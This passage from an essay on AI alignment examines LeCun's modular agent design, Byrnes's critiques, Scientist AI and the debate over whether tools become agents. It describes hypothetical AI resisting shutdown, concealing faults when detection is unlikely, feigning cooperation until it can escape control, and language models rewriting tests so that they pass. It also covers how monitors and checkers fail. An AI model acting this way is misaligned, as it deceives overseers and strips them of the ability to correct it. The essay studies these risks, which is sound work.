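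He also rejects the fear that intelligent machines will want to take over. In his slides, he calls it a projection of human nature onto machines and says that intelligence is not correlated with a desire to dominate, even among people. He would solve the remaining problems by trial and error in sandboxes (closed test environments). He compares designing objectives to writing laws, which people have long made for themselves and for "superhuman entities", presumably companies and states. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compared the risk to that of air travel and considered major harm extremely unlikely in a properly engineered system.

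Byrnes would partly agree. In his account, the learned part of the brain has no motives of its own, so greater intelligence adds neither a wish to dominate nor a wish to help. But he disagrees that an agent needs a drive to dominate before it seeks control, because control helps satisfy almost any other drive.

### Drives that reward independence

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) starts with three drives that LeCun suggests: hunger, pain and curiosity. An AI that dislikes a low battery may realize that people might not recharge it. That gives it a reason to charm them into doing so or, better still, to gain the ability to recharge without asking. Similarly, an AI that dislikes pain has a reason to remove people's power to hurt it, and a curious AI has a reason to make sure that nobody can confine it to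 dull work.

None of these drives refers to people or power. The incentive arises when the agent's world model represents people as a possible obstacle, so a better world model strengthens the incentive. LeCun's list also includes a reward for actions that have an observable impact. Byrnes does not single out this reward, but it seems at least as problematic, because an agent with more control can have more impact.

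The argument shows the direction of the incentive but not how strong it is. A delivery robot that plans two minutes ahead and knows nothing about its dispatcher's intentions can do little about them. But Byrnes is concerned with AI that can invent technology and pursue long projects, which LeCun also hopes to build eventually.

LeCun's list also contains drives that would counter these, such as enjoying human company and finding people's pain unpleasant. An agent with both would have conflicting motives, as people do. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to build the prosocial drives, and he sees no strong reason to expect them to outweigh the others.

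### A frozen classifier for kindness

LeCun describes the social drives in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would implement them. In his version, the engineers record video from the robot's cameras and pay people to label the frames. The labellers score each frame out of ten on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby feel joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. The engineers combine the scores into a weighted average, with a negative weight for pain, and train a network to predict this average from any frame. They then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

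Suppose every weight is 0.2. On a pleasant afternoon in the office, the scores might be 6 for interaction, 5 for joy, 8 for company, 2 for praise and 1 for pain. The total is 0.2 × (6 + 5 + 8 + 2) − 0.2 × 1 = 4.0. Byrnes then imagines that the AI has strapped people into beds and put them on heroin drips, and that they deliriously keep thanking it. He gives this scene 10 for each of the first four questions and 0 for pain, for a total of 8.0, the highest possible.

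Byrnes presents the scene as one of countless possible failures and does not predict that an AI would choose it. A person can know that heroin would feel good and still avoid it, because people choose plans by their learned values, not directly by innate reward. An AI's critic might likewise never learn to assign a high value to the drips.

However, the critic introduces a second source of error. The frozen classifier has to classify scenes unlike any the labellers saw, and the critic has to estimate the intrinsic cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Networks can easily be wrong on such unfamiliar inputs, and here the agent itself is searching for the inputs.

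To illustrate the first problem, Byrnes describes an AI that enjoys watching films of happy people because the films happen to trigger the classifier. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain strange textures produce enormous scores, which gives it a reason to stop anyone from switching the films off. For the second problem, he imagines an AI choosing among a vast range of plans, including some that would use new technology to change the world. If the critic mistakenly gives one bizarre plan a very low cost, the search will tend to find that plan, and the AI will think it is brilliant.

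Searching makes the errors worse. Suppose every available plan has a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner compares ten plans, the lowest estimate will average about 8.5. With 1,000 plans it will average about 6.8, and with a million about 5.1. The lowest estimate keeps falling even though all the plans are equally good. In practice, errors on unfamiliar inputs can be much larger.

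One reader objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost receives the world model's representation rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the classifier's errors less severe, but he expected labelling to become harder. The representation may include how the AI is thinking about a scene, and a person can feel physically well while in mental distress. The representation also changes as the world model learns, but the classifier has to stay fixed.

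Another reader pointed out that an agent can avoid a cost without tampering with anything. If it dislikes seeing people in pain, it can arrange for harmful work to happen out of its sight. The delivery robot, for example, could take a corridor where it can't see the person it knocked over.

Engineers in 2026 could replace the classifier with a language model that judges a description of the scene against written principles. A commenter on a later post by Byrnes notes that developers already train language models in roughly this way. Such a judge would almost certainly reject the heroin drips. Byrnes argues that learned rewards in general change the form of the exploitation without ending it, because the judge is still a network with errors and the planner still searches for them. The planner would have to search longer to find a serious error in a better judge, but nobody has measured how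 much longer for an agent like LeCun's.

### Repairs that leave the architecture alone

The simplest reply is to delete the three troublesome drives. Byrnes doubts that an AI could learn well without curiosity, although in *Two subsystems* he suggests that designers could probably switch it off later, since a knowledgeable AI would have learned that seeking new information helps with its other goals. His main objection to deleting the drives is that useful goals create the same incentives. An AI that wants to design a better solar cell, for example, also benefits from staying in operation and gaining resources. Deleting hunger and pain would still help with a machine as limited as the delivery robot, since a fixed rule can send it to the charger.

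Treating the AI well may not be enough to keep it cooperative if it lacks social drives. People feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, and many of them are excellent colleagues, but Byrnes argues that they also have drives that make kindness and friendship rewarding in themselves. A sociopath also feels hunger and pain, and may return kindness only while doing so is useful. Good treatment would give an AI without social drives a reason to cooperate in its present circumstances, but that reason could disappear when they changed.

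A third hope is that an AI with enough common sense will understand what its designers meant. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) distinguishes understanding a norm from caring about it. For example, someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but this gives them no reason to join the queue unless they already want ice cream or like to do what others do. In LeCun's design, common sense belongs in the world model, which the planner uses to predict that people would object to a plan. That prediction affects the planner's choice only if a term in the cost responds to the objection.

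Designers could instead give the AI no preferences about the distant future. If it cares only about the next hour, it has little reason to spend years gathering power. Byrnes accepts that this might work, but the AI would also lose the ability to make good long-term plans, which is much of what developers want. He regretfully thinks that human-level AI probably needs long-term goals.

Byrnes prefers to add a preference about the whole course of a plan. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) describes an AI that scores each plan both for how many paperclips will eventually exist and for how well the plan fits the idea that people remain in control throughout. If the second score covered only the final state, the AI could disempower everyone now and hand control back later. LeCun's guardrails have the right form for this, because they apply to every predicted state. Neither researcher has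 explained how to compute whether people are in control.

LeCun and Byrnes also nearly agree about unfamiliar situations. LeCun's slides list preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space as an unsolved problem. Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing plans that lead to unfamiliar situations, but the obvious versions would also stop the AI from learning new things or doing research, which would often be acceptable for a delivery robot.

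### Leventov's extra modules

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023) replies to Byrnes by proposing changes to the architecture, including an Altruism Controller. This controller records how much the social and self-interested terms usually contribute to plans at each level. For example, saving power would normally dominate the control of a robot's arm, while people's happiness would dominate the robot's plan for the day. If self-interested terms drive a day's plan unusually strongly, the controller makes the system reconsider the plan at a higher level or has the configurator adjust the actor.

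Suppose social terms usually account for 70% of the benefit the delivery robot expects from a day's plan. A plan to occupy every charger in the building gets only 5% of its benefit from them, so the controller intervenes. But the heroin plan gets nearly all its benefit from the social terms, because the classifier gives it a perfect score. The controller might notice that the situation is new, but the plan would pass its main check. Correcting the balance between drives works only if the drives measure the right things.

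Leventov's other addition, which addresses this more directly, is to train separate critics to judge whether a plan is sound by the standards of ethics, science, game theory and other disciplines. He concedes that people disagree about these subjects, that the work might require something like the Manhattan Project, and that a network may not be able to learn an abstract discipline by imitation. He also accepts that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. He argues that the other practical approaches cannot be proved safe either.

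Byrnes answered that he could not picture the source code. He said he would have no idea how to write a program that matched even one person's judgement of whether a plan showed good philosophy or physics. Leventov responded with another article, which proposes training the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model.

In the comments on Byrnes's critique, Leventov also suggested slowing the world model's learning so that the critics and the people supervising them could keep up. He thought its higher levels might have to stay almost unchanged for five years at a time. Slower learning would help a classifier that cannot adapt to a changing representation, but it would remove much of the continual learning that makes the design attractive.

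### Three classes of innate drive

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to lack human kindness unless researchers deliberately try to include it. He reaches this view by dividing possible drives into three classes.

| Class | Examples | Present in people | Expected in future brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: needed for general intelligence | Curiosity; perhaps attention to people and language | Yes | Yes |
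| B: all other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, sense of fairness, hunger, pain | Usually, with large differences | Only if researchers work out how they function and developers include them |
| C: anything else a programmer can write | Raising a bank balance; inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes |

He puts social instincts in class B because people can be highly capable without the usual ones. Sociopaths can understand science, language and other people, and carry out elaborate plans. Autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala, also have general intelligence, although their social drives differ from the average and from one another's. Developers could therefore build AI with human-level ability without reproducing sympathy.

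Programmers would have an easy substitute in class C. If they want an AI to make money, they can reward it for increasing a bank balance. Byrnes expects this to work well at first, but once the AI is capable enough, it may raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website. A drive to do whatever a supervisor wants also belongs to class C, but nobody knows how to write it.

LeCun's intrinsic cost includes drives from all three classes: curiosity from A, empathy and hunger from B, and a reward for fulfilling a particular program from C. Because he includes empathy, he is an exception to the prediction that developers will ignore social drives. The prediction that they will not know how to build such drives is harder to rule out in his case, since he describes them in only a few phrases.

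People's kindness suggests that a solution exists. In a comment, Byrnes guessed that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of simplified code, and that AI would need only a fraction of them. He also warns that the same drives might produce kindness only in someone who grows up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed.

### Rewards that depend on getting caught

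Byrnes (2025) complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may devote only a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can reverse the behaviour. If developers give the game-playing program AlphaZero +1 for losing and −1 for winning, the same training makes it very good at losing.

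Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. In practice they are the same, because the program can penalize only the lies it detects. Suppose the delivery robot gains 1 by hiding the fact that it damaged a parcel, and loses 10 if the dispatcher finds out. With a 20% chance of discovery, hiding the damage is worth 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1, so the robot does better by being honest. If it learns to hide damage so well that the chance falls to 5%, hiding it is worth 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and training then reinforces concealment instead of honesty.

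LeCun's comparison with law-making has the same weakness. Laws also punish only offences that are discovered. They work as well as they do partly because most people have some wish to behave decently and few are powerful enough to escape the police.

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions or the state of the world. He argues that such rewards will eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. He thinks human social drives work differently because they respond to thoughts. For example, someone who realises an hour after hearing a puzzling remark that it was a compliment feels pleased, although nothing outside them has changed.

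In his account, the Thought Assessors make this possible by extending innate responses to learned ideas. A person who sees a large spider and then closes their eyes stays afraid, because the thought of the spider still triggers the response.

LeCun's design could perhaps use something similar, because its cost module scores the agent's own representation of the world. If the robot's world model represents that a parcel is damaged and that the dispatcher thinks it is intact, a cost term could penalise the mismatch even if the dispatcher never found out. Engineers would have to locate both beliefs in the representation and keep track of them as the model learned. Minimising the cost would also tend to steer the planner towards states in which the mismatch was hard to detect.

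Training an agent to fit its reward more closely does not necessarily help, because a critic that fits the reward perfectly has also learned its mistakes. Designers could stop updating the critic before it learns to exploit those mistakes. Byrnes thinks a single global stopping point is too crude, and that more selective limits are also a problem because they make the result depend on what the agent happened to learn first.

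### Sympathy, approval and pride

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), published in July, tries to apply Byrnes's work on human drives directly to AI. It concentrates on two drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant for a person to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. Approval Reward works similarly when the friend is thinking about that person. It makes people want others to like them, and eventually leads them to take pride in being the kind of person others would admire.

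Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very capable AI. An agent that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible might put everyone on heroin drips, even if no classifier made a mistake. Byrnes hopes approval would counteract this by giving the AI pride in honesty and in respecting what people want.

Much of the post is an argument between an optimist and a pessimist, both of whom represent Byrnes's own views. The pessimist says that pride may depend on some chance of getting caught, which would vanish if the AI became far more powerful than people. The optimist answers that people can be proud of how they would look to a fictional character, whom they cannot deceive. He concludes that motives robust to great differences in power can exist, but do not arise automatically.

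The AI would also need the right idea of whose feelings matter. If its idea is too narrow, it may be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, and if its idea is too broad, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Sympathy may also gradually weaken pride, for instance if the AI slowly shifts society's norms until people accept the drips.

To build the two drives, Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch a lot of video, then finding and labelling the concepts of human emotions it forms so that fixed code can use them. This again relies on interpreting a model that keeps changing. He writes that he has "no great plan for controlling AGI motivations at all", only sketchy ideas for certain targets. Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, agrees that the brain's steering system is a promising place to look for such ideas.

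### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton offered a different solution in their 2025 preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, and would let users adjust the reward. If a user asks to become fitter, a network might compute a reward from their heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent would try to maximise that reward, and the system would use the user's satisfaction to fine-tune which signals the network rewards.

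Byrnes's reply lists ways the AI could score well without helping the user. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. Asked to help someone learn Spanish over five years, it could make copies of itself to gather money in case money turned out to be useful. If satisfaction counts toward its score, it could use force to get positive feedback.

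Silver suggested in a podcast that feedback would correct such behaviour early, because an AI that began to cover the world in paperclips would cause distress, detect it and change its reward. Byrnes answers that an AI rewarded for fewer signs of distress can also earn that reward by suppressing the signs. He argues that every reward available to the upper level is dangerous, so choosing among them more cleverly does not help.

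The same objection applies to LeCun's configurator, which chooses weights for a fixed set of drives. But Byrnes's examples do not prove his assumption that a mixture of flawed signals must be dangerous. A reward that requires the step counter, the heart monitor and a doctor's examination to agree is harder to cheat than any one of them. His case is strongest for an AI capable enough to cheat all three.

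### Testing, repair and real cases of exploitation

Researchers already handle exploited rewards by watching for exploits and fixing them. In a well-known example, a program trained to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners collected points by circling while on fire instead of following the course. Its designers could change the reward or remove the targets it was hitting, then retrain it. LeCun's plan to test agents in sandboxes relies on the same cycle.

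Byrnes expects this cycle to keep working and producing more impressive systems until an AI can predict the repair. A capable planner would treat the designers' intervention as another obstacle and might behave well until they could no longer stop it. The comparison with aircraft is weak here, because engineers can learn from a faulty wing that behaves the same whether or not they are inspecting it. The delivery robot is much more like the wing than like such a planner, so testing is a reasonable way to make it safe.

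Exploitation also occurs in language models. A model rewarded for passing software tests can replace the tests with code that always reports success. When a reader asked in 2025 about the dishonesty of OpenAI's model o3, Byrnes attributed it to a minor fault in training, which he expected the company to correct soon without new ideas. He also wrote that bad behaviour was increasing slightly as reinforcement learning contributed more to language models' abilities.

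Test-gaming by the language-model agents of 2026 is evidence that capable, general systems can learn to satisfy a measure in ways its designers did not intend, which supports Byrnes's claim that writing a good reward is hard. It does not show that the agents want power, and it is little evidence about LeCun's guardrails, because these agents have no fixed cost module that scores their plans before they act. Language models also learn much of their behaviour by imitating human text, and Byrnes argued in a July 2026 post that imitation is still their main source of ability. He therefore does not treat their apparent kindness as evidence about agents that learn mostly from reward. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that exploitation will return as a serious problem in such agents, because programmers will have to write their rewards in code rather than ordinary language.

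LeCun's design could turn out better or worse than a language model in this respect. Engineers can read its hard-wired cost terms and test them one at a time. But the planner consults the cost every time it acts, so its search can find errors in the cost during use as well as training. Researchers could measure this effect now by adding a frozen guardrail to an existing JEPA planner and letting it search through a hundred plans, then a million. For each search, they would compare the predicted number of breaches with the actual number.

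## Which features keep a modular system bounded

Some modular systems are bounded and others are not. LeCun's robot has six modules and acts as a single agent with permanent drives, while the modular language-model planner stops once it has solved the Tower of Hanoi. A translation network without separate modules is also bounded. Something other than the division into parts must therefore explain why some systems stop and others carry on.

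### Six features that matter more than the number of modules

The source of the objective matters because a person can choose one that ends, such as taking a parcel to room 312. A robot that works out its goals from innate drives may arrive at goals that nobody has reviewed. But a dispatcher can also give the robot an objective with no end point, such as keeping the whole campus supplied.

An objective that lasts from one task to the next makes gathering resources worthwhile. Suppose the robot can spend ten minutes obtaining a master key that will save it one minute on every delivery. Getting the key loses the robot nine minutes overall if its objective covers only the present parcel, but saves it 390 minutes if the objective covers the next 400 parcels. In general, a resource that takes c minutes to acquire and saves s minutes per task is worth acquiring only when the objective covers more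 than c/s tasks. One very long task can have the same effect as a lasting objective.

It also matters whether engineers train the parts on the final outcome. Suppose the robot slows down near people. Training its perception module to match labelled images pushes the module towards reporting everyone in view. If engineers train it on delivery times instead, they favour a module that misses a few people, because the robot then arrives sooner. The module's output still looks like a map, but training has shaped it to speed up deliveries.

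Memory lets a plan continue across requests. A module that starts afresh each time can't carry a plan forward alone, but several such modules can if they all read and write the same delivery log. Resetting the modules every night then does little to interrupt the plan unless someone also clears the log.

The reach of a system's actions limits the harm it can do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls the actions available to a system its affordances. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Internet access gives a system much more reach than it may seem to, because someone could run an organisation entirely remotely. A delivery robot without arms can't open a locked door, but it can ask someone else to if it can send messages.

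Finally, how bounded a system is depends partly on who or what starts the next task. A robot that waits for the dispatcher after each parcel gives people a regular chance to stop it or change its work. If it sets its own tasks, many short ones can add up to a project of any length.

The table compares five designs on these features. The planner with a goal picture is LeWorldModel, and the planner made of prompted language models is the one that solved the Tower of Hanoi.

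| Feature | LeCun's agent | Brain-like agent on Byrnes's account | Planner with a goal picture | Planner of prompted language models | Drexler's set of AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the objective | Designers' fixed drives, with weights from the configurator | Programmers' reward function, from which the agent learns its goals | A person, with a new picture for each task | A person, with a description of the final position | The client of each service |
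| Objective outlasts the task | Yes | Yes | No | No | Usually not |
| Training on the final outcome | Partly, through the critic; unspecified for the configurator | Yes, alongside learning by prediction | No | No joint training | Usually separate training for each task |
| Shared memory | Yes | Yes | Recent images only | Text about the current puzzle | Only what the interfaces pass on |
| Reach of actions | Depends on its body | Potentially as wide as a person's | The area around one arm | Moves in one puzzle | Varies with the service |
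| Who starts the next task | Unspecified | The agent | A person | A person | A client, which may be another program |

The planner built from language models and LeCun's agent differ mainly in whether the objective persists and how much the system carries over from one task to the next. They have about the same number of modules, so module count does not distinguish them.

The last column depends heavily on its final entry. Suppose a stock service orders supplies when shelves run low, a delivery service brings them, and a sales service sends new stock figures back to the stock service. Each request ends within the hour, but the cycle can continue for years without a person starting anything. The services still have no common objective. If the owner adds a service that ranks all requests by expected profit, the whole system starts to look like an agent, even though every original service works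 exactly as before.

### Removing the actor and the cost

The actor and the cost module make LeCun's design an agent. If engineers removed both entirely, the system would still have its perception module, world model, memory and configurator. An operator could describe a route and get a forecast of where the robot would be after two minutes. But the system wouldn't rank routes, so it would be a predictor and not an agent. It would lose very little knowledge, because most of what LeCun's agent learns is in the world model.

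If the engineers restore the cost module but not the actor, the system can score any route a dispatcher enters. A dispatcher who tries ten routes and sends the robot along the one with the best score is doing the actor's job. If they restore the actor but not the cost module, the robot can repeat old habits but can't compare new plans. Agency therefore depends on two parts that contain little of the system's knowledge, and a person or a short program can roughly substitute for either.

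### Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed building an advanced AI of this reduced kind, which they call Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It has no cost to minimise and no memory between questions, so two identical questions get the same answer.

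Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, is intended to have no goal-directedness, and has its affordances restricted to reporting probabilities. Limiting two of the three gives some protection if one limit fails. They also accept that people might safely operate some agents with narrow intelligence, such as self-driving cars. The delivery robot would presumably be one of these.

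Scientist AI is meant to consider many theories at once. Each theory T gets a weight that depends on its simplicity and on how well it explains the data D. The probability of an answer Y to a question X is then an average over the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) P(Y | X, T)

Suppose an operator wants to know whether sending the delivery robot across a frozen courtyard would injure someone. Under one theory, which has a weight of 0.7, the risk is 1%. Under another, which has a weight of 0.3, it is 40%. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.127, or about 13%. A guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would therefore stop the robot, but it would let the robot cross if the system used only the more probable theory's estimate of 1%.

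The Scientist AI design also separates "someone wrote X" from "X is true". A language model that learns to continue human text learns to imitate people who lie or want power. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why someone wrote a false statement, perhaps by considering the writer's motives.

Bengio and colleagues consider whether a theory could contain hidden goals. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial weight, so ten bits of hidden instructions would reduce that weight by a factor of 1,024. The instructions would probably also make the theory's predictions worse. This is a good argument about the theories, but a neural network has to approximate the average over them. An unwanted planner could develop inside that network without appearing in any theory.

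A formal treatment followed in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that training never reward a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. They call this consequence invariance. A predictor can then learn that a rumour would cause a bank run without training making it more likely to start one. Their central result bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

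P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by their training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

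The inequality follows by simple algebra if C is finite, so it is useful only if C and R are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, Scientist AI checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any particular error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

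Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, which would be a poor assumption here. A predictor that failed to recognise slowly growing dependence on the chatbot might misjudge most replies for the same reason, so R could be enormously larger. They acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training errors, which could show that R is too large but could not by itself prove that it is small.

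Scientist AI remains mostly a plan. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit in Montreal, lists papers but no working version among its research. The formal paper specifies what the step separating facts from claims must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues planned to start more modestly, by adapting existing language models as guardrails for other AI systems.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

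A short program can turn such a predictor into an agent. The program queries the predictor for what someone who wanted the parcel in room 312 as soon as possible would do next, sends the answer to the robot's wheels, adds the new camera image to the query, and repeats. The predictor still answers each query from scratch, and its answers may be perfectly honest. But the query now contains an objective, the growing record serves as memory, the wheels turn the answers into physical action, and the program starts every step. The loop therefore changes most of the six features without retraining the predictor.

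Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could build such a loop deliberately or by accident. They propose that a second copy of Scientist AI check each action for harm. The copy would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. They also call for security measures and laws, because someone who wanted an unguarded agent could leave the check out.

A user who only wants advice might still move towards the same loop. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that looks for the best plan using all its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of the most effective of these, so the best plan may be to let it act.

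The loop weakens the claim that Scientist AI would be safe however people used it, but it is less of a reason to avoid building one. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* points out that people could probably turn almost any advance in alignment into a misaligned agent. A loop around an honest predictor also has an advantage over most agents, because its operators can use the predictor to forecast what the next action will cause and have some reason to trust the forecast. The design in the formal paper keeps agency in separate code that people can audit, but the paper does not establish that agents built this way are safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

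### The advantages of acting

Users may gain by loosening a system's bounds even if nobody wants to misuse it. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic and a technical reason for this. The essay responds to charity researcher Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI should resemble Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one but lets a person decide whether to take it.

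The economic reason is that waiting for people is slow. If people account for a share h of the time a decision takes, and engineers make the rest k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose a planner proposes routes and a dispatcher approves each one, with each step taking half the total time. Making the planner 100 times faster then makes the whole process only 1.98 times faster, and no planner could make it more than twice as fast. As the planner gets faster, the owner gains a larger speedup by removing the dispatcher.

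People may also stop being useful for checking the system's work. In "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Someone who has approved many good routes may approve a bad one without checking it.

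Choosing actions helps a system learn. A medical trial that can stop early or move patients between treatments often needs fewer patients than a fixed trial. Neural networks similarly benefit from choosing which parts of an input to focus on. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

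This shows that being able to act is useful, but many of Gwern's examples involve actions with very little reach. A network that selects its next training image needs no long-term goal and no access to anything outside the computer. Scientist AI could also suggest informative experiments for people to carry out. The economic argument is stronger because removing the dispatcher changes who starts the next task.

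Drexler's best reply is that his model already includes agents. In a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Drexler counts the development of stable, task-oriented agents as a service. A company that wants parcels delivered without human approval can buy an agent for that task, and the agent doesn't need to rewrite itself or choose its own purposes. Drexler expects highly capable services to exist before self-transforming agents emerge, and he expects those agents to lose much of their value once services can do the same work.

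I would not expect that reply to satisfy someone worried about the dispatcher.

It explains why agents can be useful without open-ended goals, but a company that saves time by removing one approval step can usually save more by removing the next.

### Whether services can stay small

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, doubts that limited services could compete with a unified agent. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that weak services are hard to combine into a system that rivals one, and that powerful services are hard to make safe individually.

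Ngo gives his own essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he revised it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would hold the impression while another wrote the text. He accepts that advanced AI may have modules, but he expects modules whose roles and connections come from training to outperform ones that people specify. Drexler's model needs each service to perform a known task. Without that condition, Ngo writes, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination could still be dangerous in all the usual ways. This is probably the most direct objection to inferring safety from a brain-like division of labour.

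Ngo also asks who would combine the services. An overseer that can assemble them for any new task would need broad knowledge and might have to follow a plan for months. If the overseer had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, so they would disagree about whether such an overseer could compete.

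Hanson offers a more general defence of Drexler by comparing services with firms. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, and to buy it when a simple contract will do. Most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow as large as Marx expected, with a monopolist dominating each industry and these monopolists merging into a few giant firms that ran the whole economy. Hanson expects AI systems of very wide scope to need a lot of internal structure for similar reasons. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that one system will do everything, but it is less reassuring about long-term goals, because even a small firm can pursue profit for decades.

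Drexler and Ngo both warn that if one AI gives better strategic advice than a chief executive and another carries it out, the owners may remove the executive and tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler considers this threat more relevant than others. Of the features in the table, such a change would affect the source of the objective, its duration and who starts the next task, while the services themselves could stay the same.

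### One general model behind many services

Drexler published his report in 2019, shortly before developers began to rely on foundation models, large general models that they can adapt to many tasks. Many readers had pictured a separate system trained for each job. If a specialised system costs $100 million to train, and a foundation model costs $10 billion plus $1 million to adapt it to each job, training separate systems is cheaper for up to 101 jobs. For 1,000 jobs, separate training would cost $100 billion and the shared model only $11 billion.

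Drexler's best reply is that broad knowledge doesn't require a broad objective. He also treats learning a task and performing it as separate services, so a company could adapt a general model once, freeze the result and use it only for translation. The company would often have reason to make that version smaller, because large models cost more to run. Foundation models are therefore much stronger evidence against separately trained specialists than against bounded tasks.

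Building modules from the same foundation model makes them less independent. Suppose 1% of the routes a delivery robot's planner proposes are dangerous, and a separate checker misses one in ten of them. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the planner's, 0.1% of proposed routes are dangerous and get through. If both modules come from the same foundation model and fail to recognize the same dangers, the figure could be close to 1%. The engineers would still have two modules with a defined interface between them, but they might have to build the checker from a different model to get much protection from it.
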